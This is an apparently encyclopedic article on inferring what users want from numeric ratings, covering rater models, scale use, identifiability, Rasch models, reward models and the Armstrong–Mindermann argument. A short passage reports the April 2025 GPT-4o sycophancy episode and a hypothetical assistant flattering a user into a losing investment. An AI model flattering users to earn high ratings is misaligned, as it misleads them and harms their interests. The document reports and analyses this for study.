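# Inferring what a user wants from numeric ratings of generated content

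## Ratings, liking and interest: the inference problem

Inferring preferences from ratings means working out what a person wants from the scores they give. A system that generates stories, images or answers faces this problem each time a user rates its output, because it receives the rating but cannot observe the preference behind it.

Suppose a system writes four stories on the same theme for one user, who rates each of them from 1 to 10:

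| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 4 |
| Humorous | 7 | 6 |

The humorous stories scored two points higher than the plain ones at either length, and the short stories scored one point higher than the long ones. This user may well enjoy humor and care about it somewhat more than brevity, but inferring this from the ratings requires assumptions, not given in the table, about how the user turns the experience of reading a story into a number.

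### What goes into a rating

A simple equation separates the ingredients:

r = g(u(x)) + b(x) + e

Here x is an output, such as the humorous short story, and r is the rating. Liking, u(x), is how much the user likes x when rating it. The function g is the user's scale use, the rule that turns liking into a number. One person gives an 8 to anything enjoyable, while another keeps it for the best story of the year. The term b(x) is systematic error, a shift that recurs for certain outputs or situations, such as the point a user adds out of politeness whenever a story was written at their special request. Random error, e, is the remaining variation, which is unrelated to the output (a slip of the finger, a noisy room) and averages to zero over many ratings. The equation is an idealization, since real ratings are whole numbers and stop at 10.

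The system observes none of the terms on the right-hand side. If liking runs on the same ten-point scale as ratings, the 7 for the humorous short story could come from a user who liked it at 7 and reported that faithfully, one who liked it at 8 and habitually rates a point low, one who liked it at 6 and added a point for politeness, or one who liked it at 6 and hit the wrong key. The rating gives one equation with several unknowns, and rating more stories doesn't solve the problem because each rating adds its own unknowns. The four ratings give four equations, but the unknowns are four values of liking, four of systematic error, four of random error and the function g.

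If the user could rate each story afresh a thousand times, almost all the random error would average out, leaving a mean rating close to g(u(x)) + b(x). We would still observe only the sum of these two terms.

Even a careful person finds it hard to use a rating scale consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that feedback on a single item has no grounding, so consistency depends entirely on the person giving it. Someone comparing two stories can judge each against the other, while someone rating one story has to judge it against a standard held in memory.

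### The harsh grader and the flattering answer

Two separate gaps lie between a rating and what the user wants, and a system can close either one without narrowing the other.

One mistake is to misjudge how much a user liked something (u) from the rating they gave it (r). Suppose a retired schoolteacher who has not given full marks in thirty years loves a story and gives it a 7, which is an honest rating by her own standards. A system that takes 7 to mean "decent, could be better" will keep changing what it should leave alone.

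The other gap is between liking and interest. Interest, w(x), is how far an output serves the user, or how far the user would endorse it on informed reflection. These two definitions can give different results, but both consider more than the user's reaction at the time of rating. For example, a user might ask an assistant whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The assistant praises the user's instincts and says little about how restaurants fail. The user is delighted, rates the answer 9, invests and loses the money. The 9 accurately reflected how much the user liked the answer, so correcting for how they use the rating scale would not have shown that the answer served them badly.

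A version of this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flatter and agree with users at the expense of sound judgment. The update had added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists that signal among several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the sycophancy, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

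Research on media platforms has examined a problem similar to the gap between liking and interest. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models a platform that aims to serve its users but observes only what they consume and for how long. Users in the model have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want. Some spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. Whether higher engagement makes users better or worse off depends on how the platform changed its content to increase it. These findings don't apply directly to ratings, because a person who rates a story has at least stopped to judge it, unlike a person who keeps scrolling. But someone who rates a story immediately still does so before experiencing its consequences.

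Researchers often speak of a user's latent preference, the unobserved quantity that a system tries to infer. Some mean liking by this and others mean interest, and much of the disagreement about ratings starts with that difference.

### What unlimited ratings would settle

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with a model, would determine it uniquely. For example, if a coin flip decides who receives a treatment, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes determines the treatment's average effect. This works because the treatment was assigned at random, which the outcomes alone don't reveal. Lewbel concludes that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment. Identifying a latent preference from ratings requires a rater model, which is an assumed account of how ratings arise from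 that preference.

A quantity is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of candidates, not to a single one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this set the feasible set and treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on it. If the user says that the humorous short story is better than the humorous long one, this rules out every candidate that ranks them the other way, but not those that differ only in how much better the short one is. Further feedback can shrink the set but never enlarge it, though mistaken feedback may rule out the correct candidate.

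According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose choosing the option whose worst-case harm across the whole set is smallest. They acknowledge that even this option's worst case can be unacceptable, in which case the remedy is to collect more feedback, if possible.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose that one account of the user doubles every value of liking, and that g halves it again before the user picks a number. Both accounts always predict the same ratings and rank the four stories in the same order, so a system that only has to pick the user's favorite can use either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that ambiguity is harmless in an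 application if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same outcome there. Ambiguity is harmful when the candidates call for different actions, as when the user enjoys humor in one account but only rates it higher in another.

These problems are different from having too little data. If the user rated one story on one tired evening, more ratings would help, and how many the system needs is a question of estimation. Lewbel places identification logically before estimation, since no estimator can recover a quantity that the data do not determine. A system could collect ten thousand ratings from the retired schoolteacher and establish very precisely that she gives a certain kind of story a 7, but still be unable to determine whether her 7 means delight or mild approval.

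### Reward models

Developers usually use human feedback to train a reward model, which learns to predict the feedback and then scores new outputs. If the feedback is ratings, they can train the model by ordinary regression, adjusting it until its predictions are close to the ratings people gave. More often, they collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two outputs is better. The standard formula for these is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that the person prefers output A to output B as 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the reward model's score. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73%.

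Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second stage, in which developers train the generating system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the two stages as a loop: people answer queries, the reward model learns from the answers, the system trains against the reward model, and its new outputs supply the next queries. They also note that the practice tacitly assumes that the learned scores lead to the same best behavior as the person's true objective would. A reward model fitted to ratings is a model of r, so it learns any politeness bonus that recurs in the data along with the liking, and even a perfect fit would not separate the two.

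### From questionnaires to generated stories

The problem is about a century old. In his 1928 article *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist who built some of the first attitude scales, argued that when a man says his country's entry into a war was a mistake, the researcher uses that opinion only to measure the attitude behind it. Thurstone acknowledged that the man might be lying.

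Recommender systems addressed this problem using ratings of items. *GroupLens* (1994) let readers of internet newsgroups score articles and predicted each reader's scores by assuming that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again. In machine learning, Kaufmann and colleagues trace training from human feedback to systems such as TAMER (2009), which treated a trainer's feedback as a direct sample of an action's value. From 2011, researchers turned to comparisons, which don't require people to give numbers.

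A recommender works with a catalogue that already exists. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov et al., 2024) describes how YouTube Music asks new users about their tastes. The service asks about artists because the catalogue is too large to cover track by track in the time a new user will tolerate. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues write that users' true musical preferences can't be observed, and that new users have no listening history from which to estimate them. To build simulated users for testing, they looked at people who had signed up earlier and treated the artists each person played most in the following weeks as that person's real interests. This is a sensible proxy, but it isn't independent of the sign-up answers, because those answers affect early recommendations, which in turn affect what people play. The researchers expect this effect to fade as the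 listening period gets longer.

A generating system can create new items instead of choosing from a catalogue. It can write a fifth story purely as a test, such as the short humorous one with the same plot but no jokes, to vary one feature while keeping the rest nearly constant. *ViPer* (2024), a method for fitting generated images to one person's visual taste, shows what such control allows. Each participant saw eight images made from the same prompt, only one of them personalized for that participant. Participants preferred the personalized image 86.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. This is strong evidence about liking, but it doesn't measure interest, although the difference may hardly matter for a picture.

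Even here, researchers know a user's true preferences only when they have set those preferences themselves. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) infers how much weight a user puts on different qualities of an image from a limited number of pairwise choices. For five synthetic users, whose weights the researchers had set by hand, the method predicted around 90% of held-out choices. The researchers then evaluated it on 631 real users from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. They didn't know these users' true weights, and again tested whether the method could predict further choices.

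Because the system generates the content, it also decides what the user gets to rate. Kaufmann and colleagues describe active learning, in which a system asks about the cases where its predictions are most uncertain. They point out that the output that would teach the system most may be one the user dislikes. A system that avoids this risk by writing more short humorous stories, because one of them earned the 7, will collect many ratings but learn very little about anything else.

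Researchers have taken four views of this situation: ratings are noisy measurements of a stable taste; ratings cannot determine a preference without assumptions about the rater; ratings record momentary approval, not interest; and users often have no settled preference to find. These views differ on whether a rating gives more information than a ranking, how much collecting more ratings reduces error, what happens when developers train a system to raise its ratings, and whether other evidence about the user can provide the information that ratings lack.

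## The view that ratings are noisy measurements of a stable taste

Researchers who hold this view treat a rating as a reading from an imperfect instrument. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high, and varies by another half a kilogram at each weighing, can still be useful. Averaging several readings evens out the variation, and weighing a known weight reveals the constant error. These researchers assume that people have fairly stable tastes, that ratings carry information about those tastes, and that a good rater model can remove the distortions. The latent preference they infer is nearly always how much a person likes the content, not how interesting they find it.

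The best evidence for this view is that ratings are predictable. In practice, a person's ratings of three hundred images help predict their rating of the next one, which they wouldn't if the scores came only from passing moods. Many of the distortions are regular too. A reader who gives a 7 to a story she loves will probably do so again next week, so her ratings are easier to interpret than those of someone whose standards change daily. A system has to write the next story anyway, so estimating the user's taste with explicit assumptions, and correcting the estimate as more ratings come in, seems better than taking every number at face value.

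A bathroom scale can be checked with a known weight, but a user's ratings can't be checked this way because nobody has a story that the user certainly likes at exactly 7. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as other people's ratings of the same story, and their estimates are only as good as those substitutes.

### Solving for the weights

The simplest model of the user in our example adds up the effects of the two features:

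u = baseline + (humor weight × humor) + (length weight × length)

Humor is 1 for a humorous story and 0 for a plain one, and length is 1 for a long story and 0 for a short one. Suppose for now that the user reports liking faithfully and without error. The plain short story earned a 5, so the baseline is 5. The humorous short story earned a 7, so the humor weight is 2. The plain long story earned a 4, so the length weight is −1. This gives

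u = 5 + 2(humor) − 1(length)

which predicts a 6 for the humorous long story, exactly the rating that the user gave. Three ratings were enough to find the three numbers, so the fourth serves as a small test of the model. If the user had given that story a 3, the model would have needed another term, perhaps because this user finds that jokes wear thin over ten pages.

Now suppose that the system had shown only the plain short story (5) and the humorous long one (6). The baseline is still 5, but all we know about the two weights is that they sum to 1. Many different users fit:

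| Humor weight | Length weight | Plain short | Humorous long | Prediction for humorous short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The user in the top row wants short, funny stories, while the user in the bottom row wants long, serious ones. Humor and length are confounded here because they always change together. Even a thousand more ratings of the same two stories would not separate their effects, but the system can do so by writing a short, funny story for the user to rate. If the user rates it 7, the humor weight must be 2 and the length weight −1.

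In general, the rated outputs must vary enough that no feature is a fixed combination of the others. We can check this by writing each story as a row of three numbers (a 1 for the baseline, then humor, then length) and stacking the rows into a matrix X. The ratings determine the weights uniquely if the determinant of XᵀX is not zero. For the two confounded stories, the determinant is 0. Adding the humorous short story raises it to 1, and showing all four stories raises it to 4.

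When ratings contain random error, a larger determinant also means more precise estimates of the weights overall. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition of a D-optimal design as the choice of outputs that maximizes the logarithm of this determinant. If the outputs are not varied enough, software can still produce an answer. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) adds a small penalty on large weights so that the problem has a solution even when the data don't determine the weights. In our two-story case, such a penalty would set both weights to about one half, although that answer fits the ratings no better than any row in the table.

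Working systems use models of the same form. *FaST* (2025) scores each response on a set of named features and fits each user's weights for those features to that user's choices among several responses. *Personalize at Test Time* does the same for images with five existing scores, including ones for aesthetic quality and color. Choosing the list of features is the hard part in practice. Making a story funnier may also make it less sad, and if sadness isn't on the list, the fitted weight for humor will include the effect of sadness.

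### A few ratings from a new user

Random error makes a small number of ratings unreliable. If a new user gives a humorous short story a 9, they may love such stories, or they may have been in a good mood. A Bayesian estimate combines the rating with what we knew beforehand:

estimated liking = m + [var(u) / (var(u) + var(e)/n)] × (average rating − m)

The prior mean, m, is how much users like such stories on average. The variance of u measures how much this liking differs between users, and the variance of e measures the random error in a single rating. The number of ratings is n. The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves from the prior mean toward the user's own average.

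Suppose that users' taste for humorous short stories averages 6, with a variance of 1 between users, and that a single rating has an error variance of 2. After a user gives one rating of 9, the estimate of their taste moves 1/(1 + 2), or one third, of the way from 6 to 9, which gives 7. If the user rates four very similar stories and averages 9, the error variance of that average is 0.5, so the estimate moves 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of the way, to 8. After twenty such ratings it would be about 8.7.

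Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward the average. It reduces the typical error across all users but makes estimates less accurate for users with unusual tastes. Someone whose true rating for these stories is 9 has to rate them that highly many times before the system acts on it. The formula corrects only for random error, so any politeness bonus stays in the estimate.

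### How people use the scale

The schoolteacher's habits call for a model of g, the rule that turns liking into a number. The simplest version is a straight line with an offset and a stretch for each user:

rating = offset + stretch × liking

If the teacher's offset is −2 and her stretch is 1, her 7 stands for a liking of 9. Another user might rate every story 6, 7 or 8. That user's stretch would be small, so a one-point difference in their ratings would indicate a larger difference in liking than it would from someone who uses the whole scale.

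A straight line treats the steps between ratings as equal, but the step from 9 to 10 may be much larger than the step from 5 to 6. The distances between numbers may not mean anything, a dispute covered in its own section. A model with ordered thresholds avoids this assumption. It places liking on a continuous line and gives each user a series of cutpoints on that line. The rating depends on which two cutpoints the user's liking, plus noise, falls between. In the ordered logit model, the most common version, the probability that a user gives at least an 8 is 1/(1 + exp(t − u)), where u is the user's liking for the item and t is that user's cutpoint for an 8. Suppose this cutpoint is 1 for a lenient user and 3 for the schoolteacher. If both users' liking for a story is 2, the probability of a rating of at least 8 is 73% for the lenient user and 27% for the teacher.

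*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a guide to these models for researchers who study how people use computers, explains that the software estimates the cutpoints and the effects of interest together from the ratings, so nobody needs to know the cutpoints in advance.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned thresholds improve reward models. Their data were graded comparisons, in which a person says how much better one answer is than another on a seven-level scale, so the results apply only indirectly to ratings of single outputs. They trained one model to learn its scores and thresholds together, and compared it with standard models whose thresholds were fitted after training. On 448 test comparisons, the jointly trained model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best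 figures for thresholds fitted afterward were 16.1% and 48.7%. Accounting for how people use the scale while the model is learning what they like therefore seems to matter.

The same researchers deliberately corrupted the training labels. Even moving every label by one level barely changed the model's score on a standard benchmark, because the thresholds moved to compensate. When they replaced labels at random, performance held up at 25% corruption and then declined gradually. These results are encouraging for the measurement view, but thresholds can compensate only for distortions that affect all outputs alike. For example, a bonus that a user gives only to humorous stories would look like a taste for humor.

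*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that learns from ratings of short clips of simulated robots without using thresholds. At each step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions, and adjusts the model to bring the ranks closer to the ratings. Suppose a person gave three clips ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The model is off by one on two of the clips, so its loss, the average squared error, is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds. An earlier method, RbRL, fixes the boundaries between ratings in advance and pulls every clip in a class toward the middle of that class, as if the person liked all clips with the same rating equally.

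Kharyal and colleagues prove that the solutions to R4's objective are exactly the reward functions that put the classes in the right order. The proof assumes that people sort clips without error, so that every clip rated 7 is better than every clip rated 6. Even then, the result is a feasible set in Lazzati and Metelli's sense rather than one reward function.

In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two robot tasks and chose how many rating classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a class. R4 still trained the robots significantly faster and to a higher standard than RbRL on both tasks. This comparison used each task's built-in score, but participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in scores, perhaps because they cared about something else in the movement. Very uneven ratings can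 therefore train a robot, but R4 may not have recovered what each person liked.

### Separating the rater from the output

Researchers in educational testing have worked on harsh graders for decades, since a student's mark should not depend on who reads the essay. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write as

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

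Here P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the rating k, and P(k−1) is the probability of the rating one step below. In our setting, θ is the story's quality, α is the rater's severity, δ is the question's difficulty (it may be harder to score well on originality than on grammar), and τ(k) is the threshold for the rating k. If a lenient rater is equally likely to give a story an 8 or a 7, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 8 over the 7 only about 27% of the time.

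Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit between model and data as information about the raters or the questions, and do not adjust the model to remove it. For example, the threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than the one for "agree". If the estimates are reversed, people are not using the scale as its designer intended. One large hate-speech dataset had this problem with a five-point question about genocide, so its creators reduced the question to two options.

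*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which was detectable because the model had separate thresholds for each rater. Correcting for these differences noticeably changed the ranking of the sources, though not necessarily for the better.

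This method works only if raters score some of the same outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output and warn that if one group of raters scores outputs that nobody else scores, the model can't reliably separate severe raters from poor outputs. A personal story generator is close to this worst case, because every user rates stories that the system wrote for them alone. Showing all users the same few stories now and then would partly solve the problem.

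Even with perfect overlap, the model has to change before it can describe individual taste. θ is a single quality that all raters are trying to judge, which makes sense for the accuracy of a summary. But if one reader loves puns and another hates them, no single θ is right for both. Each user needs their own θ for each story, and then low scores overall could mean either that a user rates severely or that they enjoy these stories less. Researchers usually settle this by assuming that users like the shared stories equally on average, the kind of assumption that proponents of the next view object to.

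A rater model can also account for systematic errors if the system can observe their cause. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that judge other models' answers, with separate terms for the length of an answer, its position in the comparison and whether the judge comes from the same company as the model it is judging. The GPT-4 judge favored longer answers and those from its own company's models. Rankings with and without the corrections had a rank correlation of 0.80, so they disagreed about roughly one pair of models in ten. Katoch and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

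Similarly, our system could record which stories the user specially requested and estimate the politeness bonus from those. But if the user mostly requests humorous stories, politeness and humor are confounded, just as humor and length were in the two-story case.

Standard Rasch models also hold each rater's severity constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may change their behavior during an assessment and that a rating may depend on what the rater saw before. A story that follows three dull ones may get a higher score than it would on its own. Researchers can add terms for such effects, but estimating each new term requires more ratings.

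### Learning from other users

When each person has given only a few ratings, a model can apply a shared correction to a group of people. *Quantifying Aspect Bias in Ordinal Ratings using a Bayesian Approach* (2017) infers these groups from the ratings. Grouping people by age or education would be simpler but seems unlikely to work, because *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of how people answer survey questions, found that differences in scale use were largely idiosyncratic and not explained by respondents' social characteristics. A system therefore needs some ratings from a user to learn how that user grades.

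A system can use other users' feedback to learn which kinds of differences between users are common. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a method called LoRe, which represents each response as a long list of numbers and uses all users' feedback to find a few directions along which preferences vary. Each user then needs only one weight per direction, so a new user's feedback has to determine perhaps five weights instead of thousands.

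We can also pool the weights themselves across users. Suppose that, among earlier users, those whose humor weight was 1 above average tended to have a length weight 0.5 below average. If the average user has a humor weight of 1 and a length weight of 0, and a newcomer's ratings of short stories imply a humor weight of 2, our best guess for their length weight is −0.5, even though they have never rated a long story. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating the result as exact, which is unreliable when the user has given little feedback.

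Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much pooling helps to correct for scale use. The data came from PRISM, a collection of chatbot answers that people from 75 countries scored from 0 to 100. After training one reward model on everyone's preferences, Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 people that converts the model's score into that person's rating. The line has an offset and a slope, as in the model of scale use above. PEBS then shrinks both toward the population average, with more shrinkage for people whose own estimates are less certain. The test was to predict ratings that Raj had held back:

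| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reward model without correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone. When Raj fitted the lines to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the improvement was still 7.55%, which suggests that people used the scale fairly consistently over the period of the study. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful AI outputs were, the improvement was 9.66%.

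Pooling helped most clearly for people with few ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line for everyone, whereas PEBS beat the single line from 5 ratings onward. PEBS did worse than the single line at around 3 ratings, so Raj advises waiting for the fifth rating before switching to PEBS. Shrinkage is not expected to help everyone, and the correction helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Raj cautions that people from underrepresented groups may be hurt more if they have given fewer ratings.

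Most of this improvement has little to do with taste. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by only 0.74%. The gain from offsets comes from learning that one person tends to score around 80 and another around 50, and it appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. The correction also doesn't change which answers the system expects a person to prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. The model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after shrinkage. PEBS would therefore help a system decide whether the schoolteacher's 7 is a good score, but it wouldn't help the system choose which story to write for her next.

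The method also has the limits we would expect from using a straight line. On MultiPref, a collection of ordinal preferences, Raj's forecasting formula predicted an improvement of about 18%, but the actual figure was 0.5%. In a separate test with reward models trained to score coherence, the correction more than doubled the error for two of the four underlying language models.

### Predicting taste in generated images

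*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) tests more directly whether ratings reveal individual taste. Its dataset, PAM∃LA, contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images. About 15 people rated each image, on a slider with five labels from "bad" to "excellent", and each person rated 365 images on average, which gives the overlap between raters that Rasch models need. Maerten and colleagues also varied the images' style independently of their content, so that a liking for watercolor would not be confounded with a liking for landscapes.

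One model predicts each person's rating from the image, the prompt and information about the person. For a new user, it uses 15 of their ratings to find the five most similar people in the training data, then combines what it learned about them. The average rank correlation between its predictions and new users' ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for HPSv3, the best of the models that predict general appeal. Given two images, it picked the one the user had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Information about the individual improved the predictions, but general appeal accounted for most of what either model could predict.

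Part of the difficulty came from near-ties. People rarely put the slider in the same place twice, so two images that someone likes equally will usually have slightly different scores, and the test counts this as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Leaving out the hardest cases makes any model look better, and HPSv3's accuracy rose too, but the personal model's lead grew slightly. This fits the measurement view, in which small differences between ratings should be mostly noise.

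Maerten and colleagues also tested a harder set of cases, in which one person preferred the first of two images and another preferred the second. A model that gives everyone the same answer can be right only half the time on such pairs. The personal model was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% of the time for new ones. Harsh or generous grading can't explain this result, because it affects both of a person's ratings equally and leaves their order unchanged. The model had therefore learned something about individual taste, but for new users it did little better than chance on these pairs, where personalization matters most.

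Maerten and colleagues then used the model's predictions to improve images for six people from the training data, and asked participants to choose between pairs of images without knowing how the system had made them. Images tailored to the participant had an Elo score of 1065, compared with 1038 for images tailored to someone else and 1016 for the original images. These scores imply that a person would choose an image made for them over one made for someone else about 54% of the time. The effect of individual taste is small, but it appeared in choices as well as ratings, which is evidence that the model had learned more than how these people use a rating slider.

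### Accurate predictions of ratings

Most of these studies judge a model by how well it predicts unseen ratings. This tests the model of the rating, r, and only indirectly the model of liking, because a model that counts points users regularly add out of politeness as liking predicts the ratings just as well. The blind comparison of images is stronger evidence because a person choosing between two images has no rating scale to use harshly or generously, but it still measures only liking.

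Held-out ratings do not test w, the user's interest. The user who invested in a friend's restaurant gave a 9 to the answer that encouraged the investment, and a perfect model of this user's habits would have predicted that 9. The same equations might work for interest if the system asked for ratings a year later, once the user knew how the investment had turned out, but those would be a different kind of rating.

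## The view that ratings cannot fix a preference without assumptions about the rater

Each correction in the measurement view begins with an assumption about the rater, such as that a rater's severity stays constant or that users like a few shared stories equally on average. Researchers who hold the view in this section accept that these corrections work when the assumptions are true, but object that ratings alone can't show whether they are, because someone with a different preference and different rating habits could give exactly the same ratings. The objection applies equally to interest and liking, though most of the examples below concern liking.

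### Three users with the same ratings

At least three quite different people could have given our user's four ratings.

The humor lover enjoys jokes, slightly prefers short stories, and rates stories accurately on both. The polite reader also slightly prefers short stories but is indifferent to jokes, and adds two points to any story that contains them because not laughing seems rude. The backward reader has misunderstood the scale and gives the best stories the lowest numbers, so a liking of 7 becomes a rating of 4.

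| Story | Rating | Humor lover's liking | Polite reader's liking | Backward reader's liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain short | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Humorous short | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Plain long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Humorous long | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The system should write something different for each of them. The humor lover's favorite is the humorous short story, and the backward reader's is the plain long one, which received the lowest rating. The polite reader likes the two short stories equally, so the system might as well write the plain one. If the system had to choose between the humorous long story, rated 6, and the plain short one, rated 5, picking the higher-rated story would be right for the humor lover but not for the polite reader, who prefers the plain short one.

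More ratings wouldn't distinguish these three users, because they would all give the same rating to any story the system wrote. The polite reader adds exactly as many points as the humor lover's enjoyment does, and the backward reader's reversed scale exactly cancels the reversed taste. When humor and length were confounded, the system could separate them by writing a short, funny story, but no story can separate these users. The problem would be milder if we knew that a higher rating always meant greater liking and were unsure only about the spacing of the numbers, which is covered in the comparison of ratings with rankings.

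A Bayesian can still favor one explanation. Suppose that, before seeing any ratings, we put the odds of the humor lover, the polite reader and the backward reader at 90 to 9 to 1. All three explanations predict the ratings equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves these odds unchanged no matter how many ratings we collect. We would be right to bet on the humor lover, but our confidence would come entirely from what we already believed about people.

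### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put this argument in a general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior. They write those goals as a reward function, R, which scores each action in each situation. A second function, the planner p, turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's complete behavior, a pair (p, R) is compatible with it when p(R) = π.

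For a rater, R is how much they like each output, and π is the full list of ratings they would give. The planner is everything that turns R into π, which in our notation is the scale use g and the systematic error b. The humor lover, the polite reader and the backward reader are three compatible pairs of planner and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every possible reward function R belongs to some compatible pair, because for any R we can choose the planner that produces π no matter what the person wants. In our example, this would be a user who gives ratings of 5, 7, 4 and 6 regardless of what they think of the stories. Such a user is implausible, but their ratings would be identical to the ones in our example. Therefore, even if we knew someone's behavior perfectly, we couldn't infer anything about R without restricting p.

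The same point appears when we try to calculate how probable the behavior is, given a reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. To calculate how probable our four ratings are if the user loves humor, we would have to consider every way a humor lover might use the scale and weight each by how common it is. We can't calculate the sum without those weights, P(p).

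A system that is wrong about R could have high regret, which is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the system does, its regret is half the worst possible regret under at least one reward function. The system can't rule out that reward function, because the person's behavior is consistent with all of them.

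### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We might hope that liking jokes explains a user's ratings more simply than pretending to like them. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description.

Applying p to R gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than π. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just outputs π. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for every alternative. Flipping the signs of that pair gives a perfectly irrational person who always does what they least want to do. A short program can build each of these pairs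 from π, so all three are among the simplest explanations.

For raters, the perfectly rational pair assumes that each rating equals how much the user likes the story. Developers make this assumption when they fit a reward model to raw ratings and treat its scores as measures of liking. A more realistic account might describe a retired schoolteacher who marks two points low, is generous to stories she requested and gets harsher when she is tired. This account is longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it even if it is true.

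Sign flipping also works on the correct pair, whichever it is, because reversing both what a person wants and how they act on it leaves their behavior the same. The reversal adds only a few characters to the program. The backward reader's program is the humor lover's with "11 minus" added in two places, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product, along with hundreds of other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have tried and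 failed for centuries to find a simple way to separate reason from error.

The argument has a technical weakness too. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a reasonable language, one in which operations like flipping a sign are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. In a note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to regularization, which penalizes complicated models in machine learning, although Shah thinks it suggests that regularization would fail too.

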